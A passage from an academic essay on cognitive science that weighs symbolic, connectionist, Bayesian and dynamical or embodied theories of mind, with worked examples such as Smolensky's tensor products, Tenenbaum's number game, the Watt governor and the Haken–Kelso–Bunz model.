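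Critics have attacked most of the premises. Some reply that people are less systematic than the first premise implies. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa attacked the third premise by arguing that the classical theory does not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts his example of a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols) whose alphabet consists of names and verbs such as "John", "Mary" and "loves". One could program it to write "John loves Mary" and never "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas concede this, but point out that such a machine needs an extra restriction on which names can go where. A symbol system is therefore systematic by default, while a network is systematic only if something makes it so. With this defence, the argument compares how natural two explanations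 are, which is less decisive than a claim about what is possible.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that connectionists had to do extra work to explain systematicity, and tried to do it. He represented both the things in a thought and the roles they play as vectors, or lists of numbers. Suppose that John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), and that the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1). If a network simply added John and Mary, it would get (1, 1) whoever loved whom. Smolensky instead multiplied each number in the thing's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a small grid, and then added the grids:

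| Thought | First row of the grid | Second row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two thoughts have the same ingredients but different patterns, and a network that can form one can form the other by the same operation. Fodor and Pylyshyn's fifth premise implies that such a network is actually a symbol system. Smolensky thought it was a real alternative to one. Whether he was right depends on whether a vector that is spread over many units and overlaps with other vectors counts as a symbol.

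### Systematicity in recent networks

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni said in *Nature* that they had met the challenge with an ordinary transformer, the type of network used in large language models. They trained the network on many small artificial languages instead of building in anything like Smolensky's roles. In these languages, some invented words named coloured discs and others gave instructions, such as to repeat the preceding disc three times. The network saw a few examples from each language and then had to interpret a new combination of words.

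Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They generated 100 new strings in the kind of language Lake and Baroni had used for evaluation, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one string it was right 62% of the time when the colour it had to generalise to was green, but only 16% when it was yellow. It could learn an instruction to repeat something two to eight times, the range used in training, but not nine times. New networks trained without any instruction to repeat something four times could not reliably generalise to it, even though their training included three and five repetitions.

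These failures matter for Lake and Baroni's claim, but they come from a small network with a vocabulary of a few invented words and colours, so they don't show that large language models fail in the same way. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention that GPT-4 reached only 58% on the task in Lake and Baroni's tests, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the models of 2026. Goodale and Mascarenhas also did not test people on their new strings. They strongly suspect that people would do better, which seems likely for an instruction to repeat something nine times but less certain for the longest strings.

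In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue the opposing case, that modern networks combine ideas in much the way that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought required symbols. A language model can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, although its training data probably contained few such poems. About 67% of the sentences that even GPT-2, an early and small language model, produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between networks and people, since a misspelling or a change of tone can alter a model's behaviour in ways that make little sense. But they point out that people are not perfectly systematic either, and often let their knowledge of the world interfere with their logic.

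The two sides are partly arguing about different things. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) separates systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about the representations. Not all recent reviewers accept that networks behave systematically, either. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) concludes that networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality, the ability to build and understand new combinations of familiar parts.

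Large language models have made it much harder to argue that only a system designed around symbols could behave as systematically as people do, but they do not yet explain why people are systematic. A connectionist could say that people become systematic through learning, because any network with enough practice with language would end up able to think both thoughts about John and Mary. This would explain people's systematicity if it held for the amount of language that children hear. But by the estimates Griffiths and colleagues cite, people learn from 10 to 100 million words and language models from trillions, and models trained on only as many words as a child hears are much less capable.

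The networks' success might even favour Fodor and Pylyshyn, depending on how the networks achieve it. Researchers have found components inside language models that copy items from one place to another almost regardless of what the items are. They have also found patterns of activation that they can transfer between contexts to make a model, for example, produce the opposite of each word. Some of these researchers interpret the findings as forms of symbol processing. If training has caused networks to build symbols, as one would expect on the implementational view, connectionism has confirmed the classical theory for those networks. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks implementing symbols and eliminating them. More behavioural tests alone are unlikely to settle the question.

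### Bayes' rule and the number game

Bayesian modellers start from a different difficulty. The evidence people have is nearly always compatible with several conclusions, yet people often draw the right one from a few examples. Probability theory provides a standard for how to do this. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, state it as Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

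p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) × p(h′)

The prior, p(h), is how probable the learner thought the hypothesis was before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(d | h), is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The rule multiplies the two and divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses h′ under consideration, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result, p(h | d), is the posterior, which is how probable the learner should think the hypothesis is after seeing the data.

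The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's number game shows how this works. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and the player has to work out which. The program gives a few examples chosen at random from the numbers it accepts, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people immediately think of powers of two, although the examples fit "even numbers" equally well.

The likelihoods explain why. There are 50 even numbers in the range, so if the program accepts all of them, each has a 1 in 50 chance of being the next example. If it accepts only the six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, leaving out 1), each has a 1 in 6 chance. For four examples, with repeats allowed, the likelihood ratio is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1 in favour of powers of two. If the program accepted every even number, getting four examples that were all powers of two would be what a teaching page from the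 Gureckis Lab calls a "suspicious coincidence".

The likelihood alone would favour some strange conclusions. "Powers of two except 32" has only five members, so it makes the same four examples about twice as likely as "powers of two" does. People ignore it because it is an odd thing for anyone to have in mind, and the prior takes account of this. Suppose that a player initially finds "even numbers" ten times as probable as "powers of two", and "powers of two except 32" a hundred times less probable than "powers of two". If these are the only hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives the following results:

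| Hypothesis | Members | Relative prior | Posterior after 16 alone | Posterior after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 10 | 54% | 0.2% |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 | 45% | 97.8% |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 2.0% |

To predict whether the program will accept a new number, the player adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include that number. *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, an online tutorial, compares this to a vote in which hypotheses with a higher posterior get more votes. Only the hypothesis "even numbers" includes 10, so the probability that the program accepts 10 is 54% after one example and 0.2% after four.

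With a realistic list of hypotheses, a player who has seen only 16 will consider many numbers somewhat likely, especially those that resemble 16. A player who has seen all four examples will accept the powers of two and reject almost everything else. Psychologists had often explained graded judgements by similarity and all-or-nothing judgements by rules, as if people had two separate mechanisms. *A Bayesian model of concept learning*, a lecture from the University of Edinburgh, emphasises that Tenenbaum's model produces both kinds of judgement from a single calculation.

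### Marr's three levels

It seems unlikely that people raise fractions to the fourth power when they play this game. Bayesian modellers usually reply by citing the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain what a mind does. The computational level concerns the problem the mind is solving and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes the mind uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns how the brain carries out those processes. Marr used bird flight as an illustration, which Griffiths and colleagues repeat in their 2025 article. Aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, and one can understand that without knowing much about feathers.

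In the number game, the table above belongs to the computational level. At the algorithmic level, a player might do something much simpler, such as think of two or three hypotheses, drop any that seem too broad, and guess. Another player might compare each new number with remembered examples. If both players' guesses came close enough to the ideal solution, the same Bayesian model would describe both.

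A Bayesian model need not specify a mechanism. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues say that such a model can explain what people do even if people don't represent probabilities or apply Bayes' rule. They also describe a connectionist network in Bayesian terms. Each possible setting of the weights is a hypothesis about how inputs relate to outputs, the network's error measures how badly that hypothesis fits the data, and a preference for small weights acts as a prior. When the network adjusts its weights to reduce its error, it searches for a probable hypothesis without listing the hypotheses or calculating a posterior.

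An account at Marr's computational level does not commit anyone to the computational theory of mind, despite the level's name. It specifies a problem and its solution, so it fits any system that solves the problem, whether or not that system manipulates symbols.

### The exchange of 2010

Connectionists were not satisfied with this division of labour. In 2010 the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the article by Griffiths, Chater and colleagues alongside a rival article, *Letting structure emerge*, by McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues.

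Griffiths and colleagues argued for starting with the problem the mind has to solve and working down to the mechanism. They thought connectionists had committed too early to one kind of representation, the graded patterns of activation that a network acquires slowly from experience. Their own approach let them compare different kinds. In one experiment, people learned that animals such as horses, cows and dolphins had some property, and judged whether all mammals were likely to have it. A model that arranged the animals in a tree, like a family tree of species, predicted the answers better than one that placed them as points in a two-dimensional space. For questions about American cities where archaeologists had found a certain artefact, the spatial model did better.

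McClelland and colleagues replied that such structures might exist only in the modeller's description. Ants build an elaborate system of passages without having a plan of it, by moving grains of dirt when certain gases build up. In the same way, hypotheses, grammars and even words and syllables might be approximate descriptions of what many simple processes produce together. The word "memory", for example, has more than two syllables but fewer than three, which is hard to explain if syllables are discrete units.

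They also worried that the division into levels protects Bayesian models from evidence. If people's behaviour fits the ideal solution, the modeller counts this as a success, and if it doesn't, the modeller can blame a mechanism that nobody has described yet. They saw the same fault in Chomsky's linguistics, which separates what speakers know from what they say. In one experiment, for example, people reasoned correctly about causes when they had plenty of time to predict events. When they had to respond very quickly to events with the same statistics, they seemed to learn by something like the gradual adjustment of weights. The ideal solution was the same in both tasks, so it could not explain the difference.

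Griffiths and colleagues answered that they had never thought people were perfect reasoners, and that their approach was compatible with different mechanisms in different tasks. It was, but it did not predict those differences, so McClelland and colleagues were right that the Bayesian account left something important out. Griffiths and colleagues also had a good point that a researcher who began with the wrong mechanism could be misled as badly as one who began with the wrong problem. The networks of the time greatly simplified real neurons, and it was often hard to tell why they behaved as they did.

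The two groups agreed more than they seemed to. Both thought that people are sensitive to statistics and wanted explanations at several levels. Griffiths and colleagues allowed that the brain might implement their trees and grammars in "implicit and approximate ways", which is close to calling them approximate descriptions. The two groups still disagreed about whether such descriptions would be worth keeping once researchers understood the mechanism.

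### Bayesian fundamentalism

In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love published a broader critique in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They called the attempt to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, with no account of mental processes or representations, "Bayesian fundamentalism". They compared it with cognitive science's old opponent, behaviourism, which had also set aside mental processes. They also complained that Bayesian modellers seldom measured the environments to which people had supposedly adapted, which left the modellers free to choose assumptions that fitted the results. Jones and Love recommended keeping Bayesian models but combining them with evidence about mental processes, an approach they called "Bayesian enlightenment".

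Many of the replies denied that there were any fundamentalists. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues wrote that Jones and Love's arguments would be a necessary corrective if the movement existed. They said Bayesians already cared about algorithms, representations and the brain, and already practised what Jones and Love recommended. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) agreed that researchers should combine the ideal analysis with evidence about processes, but argued that this enlightened work depends on earlier abstract work. *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011) argued that Jones and Love were wrong to say Bayesian models reject mechanism, but said the mistake obscured valid criticisms in their article and that Bayesian models should meet the same empirical standards as any others.

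The 2010 article partly supports each side. Griffiths and colleagues did discuss mechanisms, suggesting for example that a person could approximate a Bayesian calculation by remembering a few examples and giving more weight to those that resemble the new case. But they listed the connection between their models and psychological processes as an open question, and admitted there was a wide gap between their models of higher thought and research on how neurons might handle probabilities. Jones and Love seem to have been largely right about what most of the models had explained so far, though wrong about what Bayesians believed.

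### What Bayesian models keep

A Bayesian model can be consistent with every part of the computational theory. Many of the models that Griffiths and colleagues describe use grammars, logical rules and other symbolic structures, which they recommend partly because such structures preserve the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. But the kind of reasoning is different. Each step preserves truth in Newell and Simon's example of solving an equation, whereas the evidence in the number game only makes some hypotheses more probable than others. One could regard this as an addition to the classical theory, with hypotheses built from symbols and compared by their probability.

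Someone who treats a Bayesian model purely as an ideal standard is committed to much less. They could accept that people's guesses in the number game come close to the ideal without taking a view on whether people think with symbols, or even with representations. They would then be leaving the computational theory aside without rejecting it. Most Bayesians did not go that far, and the comparison of trees with spaces would make little sense unless they cared how people represent animals and cities.

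By 2025 Griffiths, who had led the Bayesian side of the 2010 exchange, was arguing with new co-authors that networks provide an increasingly complete account at the algorithmic level. On this view, symbols describe the problems that people and machines have to solve, and networks approximate the solutions. This keeps symbols in the description of the task but gives up the classical claim as an account of mental processes. Connectionists had wanted that concession since 1986, although McClelland and colleagues would probably add that a symbolic description of the task can still mislead.

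Researchers who replaced symbols with networks, or certainty with probabilities, could still have agreed with the Sloan committee's statement. Connectionism threatened only the classical claim. To test whether the field depended on the broader claim, we would need to look at people who doubted that minds use representations at all.

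## Did dynamical and embodied approaches abandon the computational theory of mind?

In the 1990s a number of researchers rejected the idea that thinking is computation, which connectionists and Bayesians had kept. Some also doubted that thinking requires representations. Many borrowed dynamical systems theory, the mathematics that physicists use for pendulums and planets, while others started from the body and its surroundings. The best-known argument for their position is in the philosopher Tim van Gelder's *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), which analyses the governor, the part of a steam engine that regulates its speed.

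### States, rules and attractors

A dynamical system has a state and a rule that determines how fast the state changes. For a cup of coffee in a room at 20°C, the state is the coffee's temperature T, and a simple rule is

dT/dt = −0.1 × (T − 20)

where the left side is the rate of change in degrees per minute. At 80°C the coffee cools at 6 degrees a minute and at 30°C at only 1 degree a minute, while iced coffee warms up. Wherever T starts, it approaches 20°C. This makes 20°C an attractor, a state that the system approaches from nearby states and returns to after a small disturbance. Some systems have several attractors, and a gradual change in one of the constants in the rule can make an attractor disappear.

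Dynamicists used the term "dynamical system" more narrowly than the loose definition, under which a digital computer also qualifies because its state changes according to a rule. A program for adding up a bill gives the same total however long each step takes, whereas the coffee equation describes how much the temperature changes in a given time. Van Gelder expected cognition to be more like the coffee, because people perceive and act in a world that keeps changing while they do so.

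### The Watt governor

A steam engine drives machinery through a flywheel, whose speed varies with the boiler's pressure and the engine's load. A governor keeps the speed nearly steady by adjusting the valve that lets in steam. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, describes how van Gelder imagined a computer doing this job:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
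2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, then calculate how much it should change and how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve and go back to the beginning.

This governor forms representations of speed and pressure, passes them between its parts, and computes with them one step at a time.

The governor that James Watt fitted to his engines works differently. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens.

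Weinberger and Allen (2022), in *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition*, explain the equation that van Gelder used for the angle of the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The left side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, g, on arms of length l, and the third is friction, which keeps the arms from swinging indefinitely.

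When the arms settle, their velocity and acceleration are zero, so the first two terms must cancel out. This gives

cos θ = g / (l × (nω)²)

Suppose the arms are half a metre long. If the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, the arms settle at about 38°. At 6 radians per second, a little under one turn per second, they settle at about 57°, and at 7 they settle at about 66°.

The engine needs an equation of its own. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, use

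I dω/dt = k cos θ − G

where I is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, k cos θ is the turning force that the steam supplies when the arms are at angle θ, and G is the load. The speed of the engine appears in the equation for the arms, and the angle of the arms appears in the equation for the engine. Wheeler calls this relationship coupling, because the state of each system determines how the other one changes.

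The speed holds steady when k cos θ equals G, and combining this with the earlier result gives (nω)² = gk/(lG). No part of the governor stores this speed or compares the actual speed with it. Gravity, the load and the machine's design determine the speed. It isn't perfectly constant, since a 10% heavier load lowers it by about 5%.

### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Van Gelder held that Watt's governor contains "no distinct manipulatings that might count as computational operations". The arms and the valve move continuously and at the same time, so dividing their movement into steps would be arbitrary. He also denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, although he admitted the idea is tempting at first.

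The philosopher William Bechtel thought that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) starts from much the same definition as van Gelder, that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards that thing. Bechtel emphasises that a representation must have a user, which here is the valve mechanism.

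Van Gelder pointed out that engineers explain Watt's governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replied that they do mention that the arms rise with the speed and so close the valve, which amounts to describing a representation. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt needed something that would turn the speed into a form the valve could use.

Van Gelder also argued that the angle corresponds to the speed only when the system is in equilibrium. If the spindle suddenly goes from 6 to 7 radians per second, the arms will still be near 57° for a moment, and the governor does its most important work during such lags. Bechtel would say that the angle is then briefly out of date, since representations can be wrong. He follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in holding that they can even be wrong every time. An alarm designed to detect radiation leaks would still represent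 leaks if it had only ever gone off by mistake.

Van Gelder's deepest objection, as he saw it, was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel saw no reason why something could not stand for a thing it also affects. Similarly, a speedometer represents a car's speed even though a driver who looks at it may slow down.

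Bechtel has the stronger argument under the definition he and van Gelder share. In the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), even a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument is partly persuaded. But if the arms of a governor represent something, so do parts of many other machines, and calling them representations tells us little about minds. Baltieri and colleagues illustrate this problem by describing the governor as if it were an agent that observes the angle of its arms, predicts it and acts to reduce the error. Under a few assumptions, they recover the engine's behaviour near equilibrium. In their view, the predictive model is only an observer's description, and a theory that fits virtually any system may not explain much about cognition.

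The governor also lacks the main features of a symbol system. Its arm angles don't combine into expressions, and no part of it copies them or applies rules to their form. If Bechtel is right, the governor shows that a machine can use representations without using symbols, which connectionists already believed about networks.

Whether the governor computes also depends on how one defines computation. Wheeler notes that one could call it an analogue computer, because it turns engine speeds into valve settings. Van Gelder did not object to this use of the word, but he thought traditional cognitive scientists meant something more specific by computation, namely manipulating representations in ways that make sense given what the representations mean.

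Weinberger and Allen doubt that one can tell from a smooth equation whether a system has distinct steps. They point out that the equation for the arms treats the engine's speed as a constant, although the speed varies in the other equation, so the modeller has already divided up the process for convenience. They also discuss simulated agents that Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer "evolved" to open their mouths for edible food and close them for inedible food. Different smells predicted the two kinds of food, but the smells occasionally swapped meanings, so an agent had to learn from its mistakes. The simplest successful agents had three model neurons, whose activity changed continuously. Yet just after each smell or taste, their activity tended to fall into one of a few clusters, so the researchers could also describe the agent as a finite-state machine, a simple computer that jumps between a small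 number of states. For these agents, at least, the dynamical and computational descriptions were both correct.

### Two hands and one equation

Nobody thinks a governor has a mind, so van Gelder's argument needed models of things that people do. The most successful one concerns rhythmic movement. *Entrainment and motor emulation approaches to joint action* describes the experiments by the psychologist Scott Kelso that led to it. Participants held their forearms in front of them and rotated their wrists, slowly at first, with one hand facing down while the other faced up. As they sped up, this pattern broke down at some point, and their hands quickly fell into a symmetrical one. Index fingers behave the same way. *Differing Dynamics of Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Coordination* notes that the switch happens only in this direction, so people who begin with the symmetrical pattern keep to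 it as they speed up.

In 1985 Kelso and two physicists, Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz, described this behaviour with one variable, the relative phase φ. This is how far one finger is ahead of the other in the cycle of movement. In the symmetrical or in-phase pattern, φ is 0. In the anti-phase pattern the fingers are half a cycle apart, so φ is π. Leaving out random fluctuations, the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model is

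dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers. The ratio b/a is proportional to the time that one cycle takes, so it falls as people move faster.

Both sines are zero at φ = 0 and φ = π, so in the absence of disturbances either pattern would continue for ever. To find out whether a pattern is stable, suppose that something knocks the fingers out of it by a small amount δ. For small angles, the sine of an angle is roughly equal to the angle. Near the in-phase pattern, sin φ is therefore about δ and sin 2φ is about 2δ, which gives

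dδ/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)δ

The right side always has the opposite sign to δ, so the disturbance shrinks. Near the anti-phase pattern, φ is π + δ. There sin φ is about −δ, while sin 2φ is still about 2δ, so

dδ/dt ≈ (a − 4b)δ

This disturbance shrinks only if 4b is greater than a, or equivalently if b/a is above 1/4. Once people move fast enough that b/a falls below 1/4, any small disturbance grows until the fingers reach the in-phase pattern.

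If a is 1, the equations give the following results for how much of a small disturbance remains after one unit of time:

| b/a | In-phase pattern | Anti-phase pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (slow) | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 82% |
| 0.2 (fast) | 17% | 122% |

Some of the model's agreement with experiments is weak evidence for it because, according to *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips*, Haken, Kelso and Bunz set out to reproduce features that Kelso had already observed, including the two stable patterns and the sudden switch. But the model also has consequences that they had not built in. The table implies that the anti-phase pattern should recover more slowly from a disturbance as the switch approaches. With random fluctuations added to the model, the movement should also become more variable as the switch approaches. Kelso and his colleagues found both effects in the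 next few years. *Movement coordination* (2009) calls the model probably the most extensively tested quantitative model of human movement.

*Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination* describes this as a radical step at a time when most researchers explained movement by motor programs, stored instructions to the muscles. In the equation, the switch happens because one of the two attractors disappears, without any instruction to switch. It is also hard to find a representation in the equation. The relative phase is a relation between two fingers, and nothing in the model uses it to stand for something else.

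However, a model that leaves representations out is not evidence that people have none. The equation describes how the fingers move together but not what happens in the nerves and muscles that move them. It also does not explain how the participants understood the request to start in the anti-phase pattern. Bechtel compared some dynamical explanations with deriving the temperature of a gas from its pressure and volume, which requires no knowledge of molecules. He thought some dynamicists differed from other cognitive scientists more in explaining behaviour by general laws, instead of by the parts of a mechanism, than in their views on representation, and that the two kinds of explanation could complement each other.

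### Reaching for the wrong place

A dynamical model of infants' reaching comes closer to what most people would call thinking. In a standard experiment, an infant of about nine months watches an experimenter hide a toy at place A, and after a short delay reaches for it and finds it. After several rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B as the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant often reaches for A again. Infants usually stop making this "A-not-B error" by about age one. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that younger infants make it because they don't yet understand that objects exist independently of the infants' actions.

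In *The Dynamics of Embodiment* (2001), Esther Thelen, Gregor Schöner and colleagues explained the error without referring to what infants understand about objects. Their model is a dynamic field, which assigns a level of activation u to every position x that the infant could reach for. In simplified form,

τ du(x)/dt = −u(x) + S(x) + N(x)

The constant τ determines how fast the field changes. The term −u(x) makes activation fade. S(x) is the input at each position from the sight of the two hiding places, the experimenter's actions and the memory of earlier reaches. N(x) is the effect of the other positions. Active positions excite their neighbours and inhibit those further away. The infant reaches for the position with the highest activation.

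To illustrate how this produces the error with invented numbers, suppose that watching someone hide the toy at B raises activation there to 10, that this activation halves every second, and that the memory of earlier reaches keeps activation at A at 2. An infant who can reach immediately will go to B, where activation is higher. After three seconds, activation at B has fallen to 1.25, so the infant goes to A. In the model, older infants' neighbouring positions excite one another strongly enough to sustain the peak at B after the toy is hidden, so the delay matters much less.

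The experiments that Linda Smith, Thelen and colleagues reported in 1999 fit this account well. Infants made the error even when there was no toy and the experimenter only drew attention to the lids at A and B, which is hard to explain by what infants know about hidden objects. They made it less often if they sat while reaching for A and then stood for B. If the infants' memory was partly of a movement made in a particular posture, changing the posture should weaken it. But memory for movements is unlikely to be the whole explanation. József Topál and colleagues found in 2008 that infants made the error much less often when the experimenter avoided eye contact and did not speak to them. A dynamicist could reply that infants pay less attention to such an experimenter, so their memory of A is weaker, although the model did not predict this.

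The model does not use a concept of objects, but it still seems to have representations. When an older infant waits to reach for B, the peak of activation outlasts the experimenter's actions and guides the infant's arm to the right place. The peak stands in for the location, so it is a representation by Bechtel's definition. Schöner and John Spencer later argued that such self-sustaining peaks allow a dynamical theory to include representations.

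Zednik (2011) likewise argues that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms and so have a lot in common with computational and connectionist ones. According to Weinberger and Allen, Zednik counts Thelen's work among the mechanistic explanations but treats the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model as an explanation by a general law.

### How much depends on the body

People who describe cognition as "embodied" may mean that the body shapes how people think, that thinking can extend into the environment, or that thinking requires no representations. These claims need different evidence, and someone who accepts one can reject the others.

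The effect of posture on infants' reaching supports the claim that the body shapes thinking. Many psychologists tried to show that the body also affects more abstract thinking, with mixed results. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported that people judge whether a sentence makes sense more quickly if their response involves moving in the direction that the sentence describes. For example, someone who reads that a friend has handed them a book would respond faster by moving their hand towards their body. Twenty years later, a team that included both of them repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the average effect was close to zero. Another well-known finding was that people find cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which makes them smile. Seventeen laboratories failed to replicate this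 in 2016. A large study in 2022 found that people felt slightly happier when they copied a smile, but its results for the pen were inconclusive.

These failures matter for anyone who thinks that understanding a sentence involves re-enacting the movement it describes. They matter less for the computational theory, which could still be true even if the effects were real. A computational theorist could say that posture and muscle tension are further inputs to the computation, or that people represent actions in a format suited to performing them.

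The claim that thinking extends into the environment goes further. David Chalmers, in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, writes that parts of the environment become parts of the mind when connected to the brain in the right way, and that this has happened with his iPhone. Experiments on the video game *Tetris* suggest why this might be plausible. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often rotate a falling piece on the screen to see whether it fits, because this is quicker than imagining the rotation. Players use the keyboard and screen for work the brain would otherwise have to do. But we would expect the same if the screen were only a useful tool, so the experiments don't establish where the mind ends.

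The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa deny that tools become parts of the mind. Osbeck and de Freitas Araujo summarise their argument in *The future of cognitive science is pluralistic, but what does that mean?* (2023). A traffic light or a fuel gauge has a meaning only because people gave it one, whereas thoughts and perceptions have a meaning of their own. Adams and Aizawa hold that a cognitive process must involve at least some content that has its own meaning. They add that the brain processes information in ways not found in processes that span the brain, the body and the environment.

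Both sides can accept the computational theory. A note on a phone represents an appointment just as a memory does, so counting the phone as part of the mind adds a representation to the mind. The computation itself might also run partly outside the head, and the Edinburgh thesis *Wide Computation* offers a mechanistic account of how it could.

Only the claim that thinking requires no representations clearly conflicts with the theory. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio answered it in 1994 by distinguishing tasks by how much they seem to require representations. A governor can rely on its connection with the engine because the engine is always there, but someone planning next year's holiday has no such connection with the beach. Clark and Toribio called tasks like planning a holiday "representation-hungry". Bechtel, who reports their argument, thinks dynamicists have still done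 something useful by making researchers ask whether each task really is representation-hungry.

This reply is strong because it grants the dynamicists their best examples. Even if finger movements and steam engines involve no representations, it would still be unclear how to extend the explanation to planning or regret. Dynamicists have modelled tasks that depend on absent things, but the results don't obviously favour the radical claim. Weinberger and Allen describe a study in which Randall Beer and Paul Williams evolved simulated agents to watch one object fall and then catch or avoid a second, depending on which was larger. An agent could succeed only if it retained something about the first object until the second arrived. Beer and Williams used dynamical systems theory to explain how the agents' behaviour divided into catching and avoiding, and information theory to trace how information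 about the objects' sizes was spread across the neurons. They saw the two analyses as complementary. A state that carries information about an absent object and guides what the agent does next would count as a representation for Bechtel, even if it looks nothing like a symbol.

### Was it a revolution?

Van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port presented the dynamical approach as a revolution. In passages that Bechtel quotes from their introduction to *Mind as Motion* (1995), they call the computational approach a paradigm "in Kuhn's classic sense" and the dynamical approach a rival worldview. On this view, the cognitive system consists of the nervous system, the body and the environment, and it changes continuously along with the rest of the world. The field had been in some turmoil. Lyon and Keijzer, in *The Human Stain*, cite Bechtel and colleagues' view that cognitive science had an "identity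 crisis" from the mid-1980s, when researchers rediscovered neural networks, the brain and the importance of the environment.

The philosopher Pierre Steiner accepts that there may be good reasons to think the foundations of cognitive science are in crisis. But it doesn't follow that a new paradigm is replacing the old one, and he finds Laudan's research traditions more helpful than Kuhn's paradigms for describing what the radicals want. Laudan and colleagues suggest checking whether a science's central assumptions are replaced all at once, as in Kuhn's revolutions, or piecemeal, as Laudan's traditions allow.

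By this test Steiner is right. The dynamicists had not displaced the old assumptions by 2010, since the dispute between Bayesians and connectionists shows that researchers were still comparing kinds of mental representation. The challengers also differed in which assumptions they gave up. Proponents of the extended mind usually kept representations but moved some of them outside the head. Even van Gelder and Port wrote that dynamical models leave "plenty of room for representation", since a state or an attractor could serve as one. They insisted only that the rules governing the system apply to numerical quantities and not to representations as such. The weights and activations of a connectionist network also meet that condition.

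Laudan's account also fits the history better. Steiner connects the radical views with an anti-intellectualist tradition in philosophy, which resists the idea that intelligent action always depends on prior reasoning. Chalmers mentions that people have found hints of the extended mind in John Dewey, Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Psychology had precedents too. Osbeck and de Freitas Araujo quote Egon Brunswik, who told a 1955 symposium on cognition that psychologists could not solve the problem of knowledge without analyzing the environment in detail. Later psychologists who turned to the environment were partly returning to a view older than cognitive science. However, as Laudan's critics would expect, it is hard to say exactly who belongs to this tradition, because its members agree more about what they reject than about how to study the mind.

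Some people on both sides did think the new approaches fell outside the study of cognition. Adams and Aizawa wanted to keep theories of the extended mind out of cognitive psychology. James Greeno, who studied learning as an interaction between people and their surroundings, contrasted his own perspective with "the cognitive perspective". Osbeck and de Freitas Araujo conclude instead that cognitive science has become pluralistic. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already argued for combining computational and dynamical ideas, both of which she expected a full account of cognition to need. Her *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, a reply to van Gelder, compares the dispute with one in evolutionary biology. In her view, the important task is to understand how information-processing structures can emerge in a complex dynamical system.

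### Which claims contradict the theory

A dynamical or embodied claim may conflict with the classical theory about symbols but not with the broader one about representations:

| Claim | Classical theory | Broader theory |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamical equations describe some behaviour well | Compatible | Compatible |
| Thinking is continuous and has no discrete steps | Contradicted | Compatible, if computation can be continuous |
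| The body shapes thinking | Compatible | Compatible |
| Thinking extends into the environment | Compatible | Compatible |
| Some skills need no representations | Narrower in scope | Narrower in scope |
| No thinking needs representations | Contradicted | Contradicted |

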